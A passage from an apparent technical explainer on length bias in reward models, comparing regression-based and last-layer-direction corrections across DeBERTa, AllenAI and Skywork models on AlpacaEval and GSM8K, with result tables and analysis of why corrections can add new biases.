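*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is sensitive to length because of how it calculates the likelihood of an answer, and changes that calculation to reduce the influence of verbosity. It reports that answers became 10% to 40% shorter while performance improved, particularly in reasoning. This suggests that a model can learn more than verbosity from the same preference data.

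### Checking the correction where it is used

A correction that works on average across prompts may fail when used to choose between answers to one prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by applying the regression from Huang and colleagues to four recent reward models and the older DeBERTa model. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the best. The researchers fitted the correction on one set of prompts and evaluated it on another, with 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 problems from GSM8K.

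Across all the AlpacaEval prompts together, calibration reduced the average correlation between reward and length, ignoring signs, from 0.316 to 0.037. The next table shows the correlation within each prompt's 64 answers, before and after calibration. The length-adjusted win rate compares the answers selected after calibration with those selected before it.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval | Win rate after calibration | Correlation within prompts, GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K |
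|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.17 → 0.05 | 50.4% | 0.30 → 0.02 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 48.7% | 0.03 → 0.15 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 50.1% | 0.02 → 0.11 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | 48.2% | −0.01 → 0.13 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | 51.2% | −0.02 → 0.07 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After the correction, all three Skywork models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, the four recent models had almost no preference for length before the correction, with correlations averaging 0.02 in absolute value. Afterwards, all four favoured longer answers, with an average correlation of about 0.12.

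Differences between prompts could produce both effects. Suppose an easy maths problem has answers of about 110 words with an average reward of 3, and a hard one has answers of about 210 words with an average reward of 1. Reward then appears to fall by 0.02 points per word. If two answers to the same problem differ by 20 words, subtracting that trend gives the longer one a bonus of 0.4 points over the other, which creates a length bias even if length had no effect on the original rewards. The opposite may happen on AlpacaEval if prompts that call for long answers also tend to yield higher rewards.

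Lamparth and colleagues also tested a correction that avoids this confusion. They found the direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, then removed it. On AlpacaEval, the correlation within prompts moved closer to zero for all five models, and for four of them the corrected selections won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 62.8%, compared with 62.1% without correction and 61.2% with the regression.

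These results don't necessarily contradict the DPO experiments, even though both compared answers to the same prompt. FsfairX had a strong length bias, and DPO with its original rewards made Llama's answers 22% longer. Removing a large bias can help even if the estimate of it is somewhat wrong. The recent models had less bias within prompts, so a correction with the same kind of error can do more harm than good. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the most biased reward models benefited most from correction.

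Lamparth and colleagues used one setting for every reward model and subtracted the full estimated bias. The original method also used shared settings, but tuning how much bias to subtract for each model might have avoided some of the losses. Best-of-64 with answers from a small model only roughly indicates what a policy would learn in longer training.

### When quality falls after the correction

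The largest loss in these tests was the AllenAI model's drop of 3.6 points on GSM8K, or about 29 of the 807 problems. The drop could mean that length carried useful information, such as whether a solution included all its steps. It could also mean that the correction introduced a new bias, or that removing the reward for length gave more influence to some other misleading feature.

A new bias most likely explains this case. Before the correction, the model's correlation with length on GSM8K was only 0.03, so there was little length-related reward to remove. Afterwards, the correlation rose to 0.15. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other features, such as a confident tone, so the model may have shifted towards one of those instead. In either case, the drop isn't a failure of test 5, because the regression never ruled out gaining reward through length on these problems.

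The AllenAI model also lost on AlpacaEval with the correction based on answers to the same prompt, winning 46.2% of comparisons. It already scored shorter answers slightly higher there, so it had no excess reward for length to remove. The length direction in its last layer may also have contained information about quality, in which case deleting that direction would make the selections worse.

DeBERTa is a better test because it did favour longer answers to the same maths problem. The regression reduced the correlation between its reward and answer length from 0.30 to 0.02, but accuracy stayed at about 32%. Removing the length direction raised accuracy to 36.4%, about half that of the newer models. With the length preference almost gone, this reward model apparently had little else that could identify a correct solution. DeBERTa therefore seems to fail test 5 in the same way as the imaginary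 model B.
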